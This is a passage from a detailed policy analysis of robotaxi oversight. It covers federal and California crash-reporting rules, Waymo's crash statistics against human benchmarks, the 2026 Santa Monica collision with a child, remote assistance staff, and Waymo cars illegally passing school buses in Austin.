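The third amendment is written to run for three years from April 24, 2025. But the Paperwork Reduction Act also requires federal agencies to get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before they collect information from the public. Nobody has to answer a request that lacks a valid approval number. OMB last approved the collection of crash reports on March 6, 2023, for three years.

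NHTSA announced on March 4, 2026 that it would seek another three years of approval for the order. It received fourteen comments, four of them from one person. Most supported keeping the order but wanted it changed. In late May, NHTSA rejected the proposed changes and said it would send the request to OMB. By then it was calling the request a "reinstatement" instead of an "extension", which suggests that the old approval had lapsed.

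It is unclear whether OMB has since approved the request. If approval lapsed, a company facing a fine for a report it missed then might cite the lapse as a defense.

NHTSA does not appear to have amended its crash-reporting order a fourth time. Under the Transportation Department's September 3 strategy, the agency will continue to oversee crash reporting, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026). Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) lists recent agency actions on lighting and tires but no change to the order, though such a list could easily omit one. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It would have to propose the text and take public comments, so those who lost the argument in May could make their case again.

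### Lost warnings and unreported crashes

The nonprofit testing organization Consumer Reports was relieved in 2025 that the government had kept crash reporting at all. But in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, it objected that the amendment dropped some reports and did little about crashes that companies fail to report.

In AAMVA's *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026), state motor vehicle officials argued for the crash reports that the new rule no longer requires. AAMVA argued that patterns of minor crashes can be the earliest sign of a defect, and that the rule wrongly treats a crash as uninformative when someone else caused it. For example, a car might reverse slowly into a stopped robotaxi that does not honk or back up, as a human driver might. One such crash means very little, but fifty might show that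 the software does not recognize a reversing car, a defect that would be more dangerous if the reversing vehicle were a truck.

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) overstated the gap in crash reporting because it read the rule as requiring both $1,000 of damage and a robotaxi that crashed alone or hit something else. Either condition is enough to require a report. However, companies still don't have to report a minor scrape, such as one causing $600 of damage, when another vehicle hits the robotaxi.

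NHTSA replied that it still receives reports of the more severe crashes in which a robotaxi is stationary, and that its experience supports leaving out the less severe ones. That experience is a fair reason, but it comes from years when there were far fewer robotaxis. Now that companies no longer report those crashes, the agency will find it hard to tell whether it was wrong to leave them out.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the trade association for car manufacturers, wants NHTSA to go further and stop requiring reports of any crash with less than $1,000 of damage, including those in which the robotaxi hit something. It points out that a fender bender can easily cause more than $1,000 of damage to a vehicle covered in sensors. If so, the present threshold excludes fewer robotaxi crashes than AAMVA fears, and a company would have to report some scrapes simply because its equipment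 is expensive.

Another complaint is that companies underreport crashes that the order does cover. Consumer Reports (2026) blamed the rule that a company must report a crash only if it has notice of it. It gave the example of Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of another in Philadelphia when federal investigators called after a month. Ford was receiving data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it had not designed that program to send crash data.

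Consumer Reports proposed requiring manufacturers that can receive data from their vehicles to identify and report incidents. NHTSA kept its definition of notice and pointed out that notice can come from any source in any form. This does not fully address the concern, because the definition stops a company from ignoring a report that arrives by an unusual route but doesn't require it to look for incidents.

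The weakness matters much less for driverless services. A fleet company owns or manages its vehicles, and NHTSA assumes that companies running an ADS normally monitor all their crashes. Waymo will usually know within minutes that one of its cars has hit something, while a private owner might never tell Ford about a crash. But Waymo may not know what happened to the people in the other vehicle, and it has no duty to ask, which still leaves a gap in reporting.

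Some commenters wanted the reports to be independently verified. NHTSA refused, partly because verification would delay them. It said it compares the reports with police reports, news stories and complaints, and investigates some crashes itself. Avoiding delay is a good reason not to verify reports before companies file them, but checking a sample afterwards would not delay filing.

### Confidentiality

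NHTSA publishes the reports every month, without personal details. A company can also ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the automation software version, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the crash narrative. For the narrative, the company must justify the request and bracket the words it wants withheld. Those words stay hidden until NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether the request is valid.

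These are three of the most useful items in the report. From the other boxes on the form, a reader might learn that a robotaxi hit a cyclist at an intersection in March. From the narrative, the reader might also learn that the cyclist had a green light, or that the car moved again after stopping. AAMVA asked NHTSA to add a question about the operational design domain. The form already has one, but the public may never see the answer.

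Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping crash narratives confidential, because a detailed one could reveal to a competitor how the software classifies objects or chooses a path. Waymo made a similar argument in 2022, when it sued the California DMV to stop the release of parts of its permit application, and a Sacramento judge granted it a preliminary injunction. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely count as confidential. That seems right for the movements of the vehicles and people, which any bystander could have filmed, but less clearly right for an explanation of why the software acted as it did.

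NHTSA can read the full reports, but the public and state regulators see only the redacted versions. The transportation departments of Virginia and Texas both raised concerns about access to the data in 2026, and NHTSA answered that federal law bars it from giving redacted material to outsiders, including state governments. A state that can suspend a fleet company may therefore have to ask the company for a narrative that a federal agency already has. After the Cruise crash, the DMV was slow to act partly because other officials had information that it lacked.

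### Duplication and cost

The industry's complaint about duplicate reports had some merit, and NHTSA accepted it. A vehicle manufacturer, a software developer and a fleet company might all have reported the same collision. NHTSA found that the extra reports added little and sometimes caused confusion, because staff could not always tell that the agency already knew about the crash. Now one company may report for all of them unless another has materially different information. But NHTSA loses a second account to compare with the first, and each company judges for itself whether its information is different enough to report.

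The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says the order still takes companies much more time than NHTSA estimates. The agency counts the hours spent on reports that companies file, but companies must also review crashes that turn out not to qualify. Between 2018 and 2022, manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year under an older reporting program. The Alliance concedes that not all of these involved vehicles with driver assistance, but spending half an hour on each would add 9,000 hours to the official estimate.

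The argument that reporting overwhelms companies is strongest for Level 2 systems, which were available in roughly half of new vehicles by model year 2025. The Alliance wants NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports, but NHTSA declined because those reports have informed numerous investigations. The argument is weaker for fleet companies, which have their own recordings of each crash and need to study them anyway to improve their software.

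The Alliance also asked NHTSA to shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, to match a European rule. NHTSA replied that a big change would make new reports hard to compare with old ones.

Its most far-reaching proposal is to create a single national repository and ban separate reporting to states and cities. NHTSA also wants to replace what it calls an onerous patchwork of state rules. But state reports duplicate federal ones only if they cover the same events, and California's reports increasingly cover different events.

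The reports required by the federal order aren't enough to calculate how safe a fleet is, because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. A large, careful company can therefore report more crashes than a small, reckless one. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning system and says it was never meant for such comparisons, which need mileage data from other sources.

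### California's reports on incidents without a crash

For years the California DMV relied on two kinds of report from companies testing on the state's roads. Companies had to report each collision within ten days and, once a year, count their "disengagements", the occasions when the test driver took over or the automated driving system gave up control. Disengagements were always an awkward measure because cautious test drivers take over more often than bold ones, so a company could look worse by being careful. The count also means little for a car with no driver to take over.

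The DMV's rules of April 28, 2026 focus on events that can happen with nobody at the wheel. Companies must report system failures, immobilizations and hard braking.

A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the ADS from driving reliably, such as a dead sensor or a computer fault. The car may handle it safely by pulling over, and passers-by would notice nothing wrong. But if the same part fails in forty cars, a regulator would want to know before it fails in one with nowhere to pull over.

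An immobilization occurs when a vehicle stops on the road and cannot continue by itself. The stalled robotaxi in the table is an example, as is the one that blocked the ambulance, if it was stuck. When Waymo's cars stopped during the San Francisco blackout, the federal order did not require reports of stops without a collision. Under the new California rules, the DMV should have a record of many such stops, though a car that pauses for two minutes and then drives on may not count as immobilized.

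Hard braking is the closest of the three to a near miss, the kind of event that NHTSA declined to collect data on. A robotaxi may brake hard because a child has run into the road, which is the right response, or because it has mistaken a plastic bag for a child, which risks a collision with the vehicle behind. A count of hard-braking events does not separate the two, but a rise after a software update would still be a good reason to ask the company for video.

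None of the three categories covers a robotaxi that illegally passes a school bus with its red lights flashing. The car has not stalled or braked, and its diagnostics would not detect a failure. California's notice of noncompliance can cover the violation, but only if an officer learns of it. The companies' cameras probably record far more illegal maneuvers than police see.

The CPUC collects additional data because it regulates the passenger service. Companies with its permits file quarterly reports on matters such as the number of trips, the areas where passengers get in and out, and requests for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. These figures can show whether a company neglects poorer neighborhoods, which is not a concern for NHTSA or defect investigators. The commission revised its requirements in 2024, partly to learn more about cars that stop in traffic. SB 1246, the state bill on robotaxi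 staffing, also includes quarterly reporting provisions.

A fleet company in San Francisco therefore reports to one federal agency and two state ones, which the industry understandably finds tiresome. A common form would make it easier to report crashes that all three agencies want to know about. But unless NHTSA widened its own order first, the Alliance's ban on state reporting would end the reports that regulators receive on immobilizations and hard braking. A company would again be able to withhold the fact that one of its robotaxis had been stuck in front of a fire station.

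## What crash records show about safety

A growing fleet will usually have more crashes even if its driving improves. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, as it put more cars on the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). But Waymo's crash rate fell from about 57 crashes per million miles driven in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026.

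Part of that fall may be due to a change in reporting rules. In June 2025, companies stopped having to report many minor crashes, so the same driving now produces a lower crash rate.

### What changes the answer

Most robotaxi crashes are minor. Of the 186 crashes that Waymo reported in Los Angeles County in roughly the first nine months of 2026, just over 80 percent caused no apparent injury, and 82 happened while the Waymo car was standing still. Human drivers have many minor crashes too, but they seldom report them to the police, and police reports are the main source of human crash data. NHTSA estimates that even among injury crashes, 32 percent go unreported. Comparing all robotaxi crashes with only the human crashes reported to police would make robotaxis look far worse than they are. Researchers therefore prefer to compare crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, though these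 are rarer, so it takes more miles of driving to collect enough of them.

The choice of roads affects the comparison as much as the choice of threshold. Waymo estimates that, on the kinds of streets where it drives, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90 percent below the human rate there but only 66 percent below the human rate in Phoenix.

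A robotaxi company counts crashes involving its own cars, so the fair human comparison is crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the crash figure would make a fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers look about 70 percent worse.

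Finally, the results depend on which human drivers robotaxis are compared with. The usual benchmark includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in twenty-year-old cars. That group is right for estimating what would happen if robotaxis replaced some of today's traffic, but sober professional drivers in new cars would be a stricter benchmark.

### Waymo's results

Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company takes its crash data from the reports it files under the Standing General Order. It builds the human benchmark from police reports and traffic estimates for the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

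| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The ranges in the last column come from applying the standard formula for rare events to the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages. They leave out any uncertainty in the human rate. The first range is the widest because it is based on three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers, but even the bottom of that range is a very large improvement.

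Waymo's safety advantage varies by type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, and seven that injured pedestrians, against an expected 93. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, perhaps because a carefully driven car can still be hit from behind. Waymo had 88 of these that caused injuries, against an expected 169, and they made up nearly half of all its injury crashes.

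Waymo's researchers did most of this work. Kusano and colleagues published the comparison at 7.1 million miles in 2024 and at 56.7 million in 2025, both in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The newest figures come from applying the reviewed method to later data. Anyone can download the crash list and repeat the calculation, which is more than most companies offer, but Waymo supplies the mileage voluntarily.

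Insurance claims provide a different kind of evidence, because claimants have a strong reason to report damage. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims for Waymo's vehicles over 25.3 million miles with those for human drivers. Waymo's property damage claims were 88 percent lower and its injury claims 92 percent lower, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with human drivers in the newest cars, they were 86 and 90 percent lower, so modern brakes and crash-avoidance features explain very little of the difference.

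### How well the results stand up

Several of the choices behind these figures favor Waymo, but most of them turn out not to matter much.

Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers by nearly half to account for crashes that people never report. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious-injury crashes or crashes in which airbags deploy, which probably understates its advantage in those categories.

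The benchmark for human drivers is also getting old. Waymo (2025) labels it in its data files as 2022, which was a bad year on American roads. By 2025 the national road death rate had fallen by 18 percent. If serious injuries fell as much in Waymo's cities, its 95 percent reduction would be 94 percent against an updated benchmark.

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who might get hurt, whereas a robotaxi is often empty. This must lower Waymo's injury figures somewhat. The company replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy even when the seats are empty. Its airbag results are about as good as its injury results, so empty seats can't be the main reason its injury figures are low.

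Waymo's count of serious injury crashes may be too low. The company starts with crashes that its first federal report described as serious or fatal, then requests the police reports. This method could miss an injury that looked minor on the first day but turned out to be grave. The count includes only three crashes, so two or three omissions would roughly double the rate, though it would still be about 90 percent below the rate for human drivers.

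Waymo also leaves out crashes that its car may have helped cause without making contact, because police data on human drivers don't include them. Nobody knows whether robotaxis cause more of these crashes than human drivers do.

Skeptics told the Los Angeles Times that companies have an incentive to underreport or misclassify incidents. Waymo considers it highly unlikely that it has missed an injury or airbag crash, because it must report them and its sensors record them. That seems right for airbag crashes. After the Cruise case, it would be unwise to trust the written crash descriptions without checking them, but concealment could explain the whole 82 percent reduction only if Waymo had hidden hundreds of injury crashes.

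*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types in every company's federal reports on driverless operation from 2021 to 2024 with the mix among human drivers. If automation prevents intersection crashes especially well, they should make up a smaller share of the crashes that remain. The results are consistent with Waymo's, but this method cannot show whether total crashes went up or down.

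The most important limit of the crash data is where the cars have driven. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who compiled the data the newspaper used, thinks automated vehicles are "likely quite safer than human drivers for most driving conditions", but only where they are allowed to operate today. That means mild weather and, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted, city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo's comparison includes no freeways or appreciable snow, and covers five metropolitan areas, while the company now serves 15 cities. The figures also combine years of software versions, so a bad update would take a while to show up in them.

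### Other companies

No other fleet company appears to publish a record that outsiders could judge in the same way. The Los Angeles Times reported that Zoox had 18 crashes in California in roughly the first nine months of 2026, but a crash count is almost useless for judging safety without the number of miles driven.

Tesla's robotaxis would need their own benchmark. In October the company extended its Austin service by an hour, to 11 p.m., and Elon Musk said it could not yet run later because the cars had to avoid pets that are hard to see at night. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, so a fleet that stops at 11 p.m. should have a lower crash rate than the all-day human average even if it drives no better than people do.

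Waymo's results also don't show how safe Tesla's or Zoox's vehicles are. Tesla doesn't use lidar, the laser sensor that Waymo and Zoox use, and each company writes its own software. William Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the newspaper that the best of the technology now crashes less than human drivers, but that nobody can yet say this of the industry as a whole.

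### The arithmetic of rare deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a very large fleet takes years to produce useful evidence about them. If deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in N miles is e^(−rN). That chance drops to 5 percent when rN is about 3. A fleet with no deaths must therefore drive about 3/r miles before anyone can say, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is below r.

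At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate in 2024, the requirement comes to 250 million miles. The rate fell to 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026). NHTSA's newest estimate, for the first half of 2026, is 1.02, as Potter reported in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. At that rate, a fleet needs about 294 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* puts the rate for the same period at 1.12, which would reduce the requirement to 268 million. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be enough at the Council's rate but not at NHTSA's.

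The company has probably driven more than 350 million miles by now, since it was adding about 17 million a month in the spring. That would be enough on either estimate if nobody had died.

People have died in crashes that involved a Waymo. In January 2025, a collision in San Francisco between an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles killed a person and an animal. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo, was thrown into the road and died. In August 2026, a Waymo was among the vehicles in a Dallas crash that killed a pedestrian. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of these crashes.

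Each fatal crash raises the number of miles required. A fleet with two fatal crashes needs about 620 million miles to show that its rate is below 1.02 per 100 million miles, and one with three needs about 760 million. The San Francisco and Arizona crashes both fall within the 271.3 million miles, a rate of 0.7 per 100 million. With only two crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.7.

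An analyst who leaves out the three crashes because other people caused them must also leave out deaths in crashes that involved human drivers who were not at fault, which lowers the human rate. If half of human involvements were blameless, for instance, the benchmark would fall to 0.51, and a fleet that caused no deaths would need 588 million miles.

The national rate is a crude benchmark. It includes rural highways where Waymo doesn't drive, and it counts deaths, whereas a fleet's record counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars. The rate also varies by state. In the first quarter of 2026, it was an estimated 1.55 in Arizona and 0.47 in Minnesota. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Instead, it cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided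 every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This result is encouraging, but a simulation by the company that makes the software is much weaker evidence than the injury record.

### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, turned left and drove away empty at 17 mph. Five cars were waiting in the opposite lane at a stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and hurried into the road through the gap in front of it. The Waymo braked but hit her. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

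Five days later, Waymo published its defense, which *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes at length. Waymo said the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph.

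The modeled driver is sober and already looking at the danger, which is a demanding standard because real drivers glance at phones and dashboards. This driver takes a moment to react, then brakes. If the driverless car and the modeled driver brake equally hard, the difference between 6 and 14 mph corresponds to the human braking about three-tenths of a second later, which is plausible. The car's faster reaction may well have spared the girl a worse injury.

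But "this same situation" includes the car's speed on arrival. The model assumes a speed of 17 mph and estimates who would have braked sooner, so it cannot show whether a careful person would have been driving that fast there.

A rough calculation suggests how much this matters. Under steady braking, the distance a car needs depends on the square of its speed. The Waymo had enough room to slow from 17 mph to 6, and the same room would have brought it to a complete stop from any speed below about 16 mph. The limit where it hit the girl was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. A Waymo still doing 15 mph, with the same reactions and brakes, would probably have stopped just short of her. (The speeds are approximate, and a slower car would have arrived later, when she might have been somewhere else.)

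In the document opening its investigation, NHTSA (2026) said it would examine whether the Waymo car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children nearby. It would also examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, including their speed, and what the car did after the impact. NHTSA first described the child as running out from behind a double-parked SUV. In the NTSB's later account, based on video, she got out of a car in a line outside a school. Such a line is a clearer warning than a double-parked SUV that a child might appear. The Waymo had also just taken part in the drop-off.

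Neither the NTSB nor NHTSA appears to have reached a conclusion by early December 2026. The NTSB was still determining the probable cause when it published its preliminary facts in March. A November 9 Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentioned NHTSA's investigation but gave no result.

### What a good average excuses

Waymo's record is good evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers would on the same city streets. A regulator who took the whole fleet off those streets would probably cause some injuries, as passengers went back to human drivers. Waymo also cites a modeling study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which deploying cars only slightly better than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

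The record also makes it reasonable to forgive a crash that no driver could have avoided, but it doesn't show that the Santa Monica collision was one. That collision is presumably among the seven pedestrian injury crashes Waymo counted in calculating its 93 percent reduction, which would be much the same whether or not the car should have been going slower. If the speed was a mistake, Waymo's good results elsewhere don't justify delaying a correction that it can make in every car at once.

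In Austin, Waymo had no crashes causing serious injury in 21 million miles. But by January 2026, the city's school district had documented 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, some of them after the company's repair. Crash rates don't include illegal passes unless they result in a crash. A human driver would get a ticket for illegally passing a school bus, even after thirty years with a clean record. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March.

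California's freeway ban is a sensible response to this kind of evidence. The DMV stopped Waymo from driving on freeways, where it had a known fault and no published safety comparison, and let it continue on city streets, where its record is strong.

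## What remote staff can and cannot do

Companies that run driverless fleets employ people to help their vehicles remotely. These staff may monitor vehicles or their status reports for signs of trouble. They may also provide remote assistance, which means sending information or advice to the automated driving system (ADS) while it continues to drive. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle directly. A slow connection causes the most problems in remote driving because the vehicle depends on the remote driver from moment to moment.

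Much of what the public knows about this work comes from seven companies' replies to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, who sent them 14 questions on February 3, 2026. Markey published Aurora's reply, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), with letters from Tesla, Waymo, Zoox and three smaller developers, May Mobility, Motional and Nuro.

### From the car's request to the human's answer

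Waymo described the process in the most detail in its letter to Markey. When the ADS meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request to a pool of staff, and it may do so even when it could confidently proceed. Software assigns the request to a free assistant who has passed a test for that type of question. The assistant looks at the scene and either answers the question or suggests a path. Meanwhile, the ADS keeps control of the car and acts on what its own sensors detect. When the advice arrives, the ADS checks it against the current scene, then follows, delays or rejects it. The assistant returns to the pool to wait for a request from another car.

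In a request Waymo has shown on video, an assistant suggested a route, but the ADS held the car back because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road cleared, the car reversed to make room. The assistant then suggested merging back into the road, and the ADS did so.

Waymo said the average time between a request and the assistant's advice is "a matter of seconds", including the time the assistant spends thinking. It also said the automated driving system resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers.

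At May Mobility, staff can also approve a choice that the ADS proposes but that may fall outside its pre-approved driving behavior. This is closer to giving permission than giving information, and the human's judgment matters more than the word "assistance" suggests.

Remote staff also help after a crash. When a Waymo hit the girl in Santa Monica, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, according to the NTSB. A person therefore helped decide when the car moved. But Waymo told Markey that it designed the ADS to pull over after a collision with or without human confirmation, the kind of behavior that made the Cruise crash worse.

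### How the companies differ

The table compares what five of the companies told Markey or his staff. A millisecond (ms) is a thousandth of a second.

| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? | Where staff work | One-way communication delay | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from an unused 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Median of 150 ms for US centers, 250 ms for those abroad | Shifts of about 9 hours |
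| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Austin, Palo Alto | Not disclosed | About 7.5 hours of active work |
| Zoox | No | United States | 333 ms at worst | Not disclosed |
| Aurora | No | Coppell (Texas), Pittsburgh | Not disclosed | 12-hour shifts |
| May Mobility | No | Ann Arbor (Michigan) | Usually 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | About 7 hours of active work |

Tesla is the clear exception. Its staff can change the car's path, move it a short distance forward or backward and, as a last resort, drive it. They can take control only when the car is stationary or barely moving, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla's reason for allowing this is that a car stuck in a dangerous place would otherwise have to wait for a police officer or a Tesla employee to come and move it.

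Aurora argued against giving remote staff driving controls. Its trucks do not accept remote steering, braking or acceleration, so neither an employee nor an intruder on the network can drive one. This avoids a serious security risk, though it also means staff cannot move a stuck truck from the office. That trade-off seems sensible for a heavy truck on a freeway, but less clearly so for a small car blocking an intersection.

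Waymo has a tool that falls somewhere between advice and driving. It lets a specially trained employee in the United States prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, with its wheels at a fixed angle, to get out of a lane on a high-speed road. Waymo does not call this remote driving, though it's hard to see how it differs. The company said that nobody had used the tool outside training.

Zoox wrote that its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until the automated driving system sends a request. Waymo's assistants do not watch cars between requests. Tesla's assistants watch a queue of requests and cannot connect to a car whenever they like. None of the five companies described having a person follow one vehicle through a driverless trip, ready to step in.

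### What the companies would not disclose

Markey's staff published their conclusions in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). They had five main findings:

1. Every company refused to disclose how often its remote staff intervene.
2. Waymo is the only one that uses staff overseas.
3. Waymo is also the only one with a substantial share of remote staff who lack a US driver's license.
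4. Communication delays vary widely, and each company sets its own limit.
5. Every company claimed that its ADS would ignore dangerous advice, but an incident in Austin casts doubt on that.

The companies avoided the question about frequency. Tesla did not address it in its reply. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies". May Mobility argued that its rate was constantly changing and that companies' figures were not comparable. Waymo called the data a trade secret and added that the raw number of requests was not material to judging its ADS.

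Waymo is right that the raw number of remote sessions can mislead, since a cautious ADS that often checks with a human could look worse than an overconfident one that rarely does. But Markey also asked for the proportion of sessions that changed the vehicle's driving plan, which would exclude questions the ADS resolved by itself. Motional showed that a company can publish informative data while revealing little about its operations. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by March 2026. Motional did not disclose the total number of interactions.

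Cruise disclosed more about how often staff assisted its cars, but only after the cars were off the road. In November 2023 it told CNBC that a car started a remote assistance session every four to five miles. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that staff were assisting the cars 2 to 4 percent of the time.

Waymo's other figures give a rough upper limit on the share of driving time its remote assistants could attend to. In February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time, half of them in the Philippines, and its cars drove more than 4 million miles a week. Seventy people around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or one hour for every 340 miles. If the cars average 15 mph, 340 miles takes nearly 23 hours to drive. Even if the assistants never paused, they could attend to each car for an average of only about 4 percent of its driving time.

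The calculation makes clear that remote staff are not secretly driving Waymo's cars. But it does not show that the cars need less help than Cruise's did, because the same staff could still give a ten-second answer for almost every mile driven. The actual rate of help may be far lower, and Waymo could resolve the question by publishing it.

Markey also asked for a description of every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional replied that it had none. May Mobility referred him to NHTSA's crash reports, which leave out near misses. Waymo declined to answer, citing confidentiality. It sent its letter on February 17, five weeks after a wrong answer from one of its remote assistants led a car to pass a school bus in Austin. The NTSB was already investigating, and its rules restrict what the companies involved may reveal, but Waymo did not cite those rules.

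### When delay matters

A reply from remote staff can be late because the signal takes time to travel or because the human takes time to think. At 25 mph, a car covers 11.2 meters a second. The typical delay between a Waymo and one of the US centers is 150 milliseconds, during which the car travels 1.7 meters. For the Philippines, the typical delay is 250 milliseconds, and the car travels 2.8 meters. If the assistant then thinks for five seconds, the car travels another 56 meters.

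Signal delay is critical in remote driving because video has to reach the office and commands have to travel back, so the driver is always steering by an old picture. Markey's office cited research by Neumeier and colleagues (2019) suggesting that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Motional told the senator's staff that information takes about 300 milliseconds to travel from the car to the office and 80 to return. Motional's staff do not drive its cars, but if they did, a car at 25 mph would move 4.2 meters during those 380 milliseconds, not counting the driver's reaction time. With the same delay, a car at Tesla's limit of 10 mph would move 1.7 meters. A low speed limit is therefore a good safeguard, though 1.7 meters is still enough to hit someone who steps out just in front of the car. Tesla checks the quality of the connection before its cars accept commands,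 but it didn't tell Markey how long its delays are.

Advice is different because the car usually does not have to keep moving while it waits. Motional's cars are typically stationary or traveling very slowly during an exchange. The scene around the car can still change, though. In five seconds, a child walking at 1.4 meters a second covers 7 meters, about the width of two traffic lanes. A path that looked clear to the assistant may have a child in it by the time the advice arrives, so the ADS must check it again before the car moves.

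Markey's office argued that when a vehicle in a dangerous situation needs guidance, every millisecond counts. The companies replied that they do not rely on assistants to prevent collisions. The companies have the stronger argument, because a person who needs several seconds to understand a scene can't prevent a crash half a second away, even with a perfect connection.

When a vehicle asks remote staff for advice, a long wait for an answer is a bigger problem than signal delay. Aurora designed its trucks to pull safely off the freeway if nobody answers, which works if there is somewhere to pull off. A robotaxi stopped in an intersection may block traffic until help comes. Waymo says the San Francisco blackout caused a surge of requests from cars at dead traffic signals, which created a backlog. Median signal delay would not reveal such a problem, so regulators would learn more from the longest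 waits for a human answer on the worst day of the year.

This also makes the distance to the Philippines less important. A car going 25 mph travels 1.1 meters during the extra 100 milliseconds of delay, and a stopped car doesn't move. Markey's office has a stronger objection about licenses, because a Philippine license is unlikely to test knowledge of American school bus laws. Waymo replied that it trains overseas staff on local road rules and reserves the most complex emergencies for its US team. Republican Representative Buddy Carter was unconvinced and asked the Transportation Department to investigate the overseas staff, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

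### The Austin school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to remain stopped. In 2024, the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) put cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who pass illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In the fall of 2025, the cameras began recording Waymo vehicles passing buses illegally.

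In the recall report it filed with NHTSA, Waymo traced many of the incidents to a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the ADS predicted other road users' behavior. The ADS already had a feature meant to keep the car from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, this feature sometimes caused a car that had stopped for a school bus to calculate that it was blocking the bus and illegally drive on.

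The federal investigation began with a news report about a different city, Atlanta, where a Waymo passed a school bus on September 22. NHTSA opened an evaluation in October, recorded in its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency's summary listed that media report and no crashes.

On November 5, Waymo began installing a repair and wrote to Austin ISD that software updates were in place. The district's lawyer replied on November 20 that the district had counted 19 illegal passes since the school year began, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's assurance (Austin ISD, 2025). In one of those five, a Waymo drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

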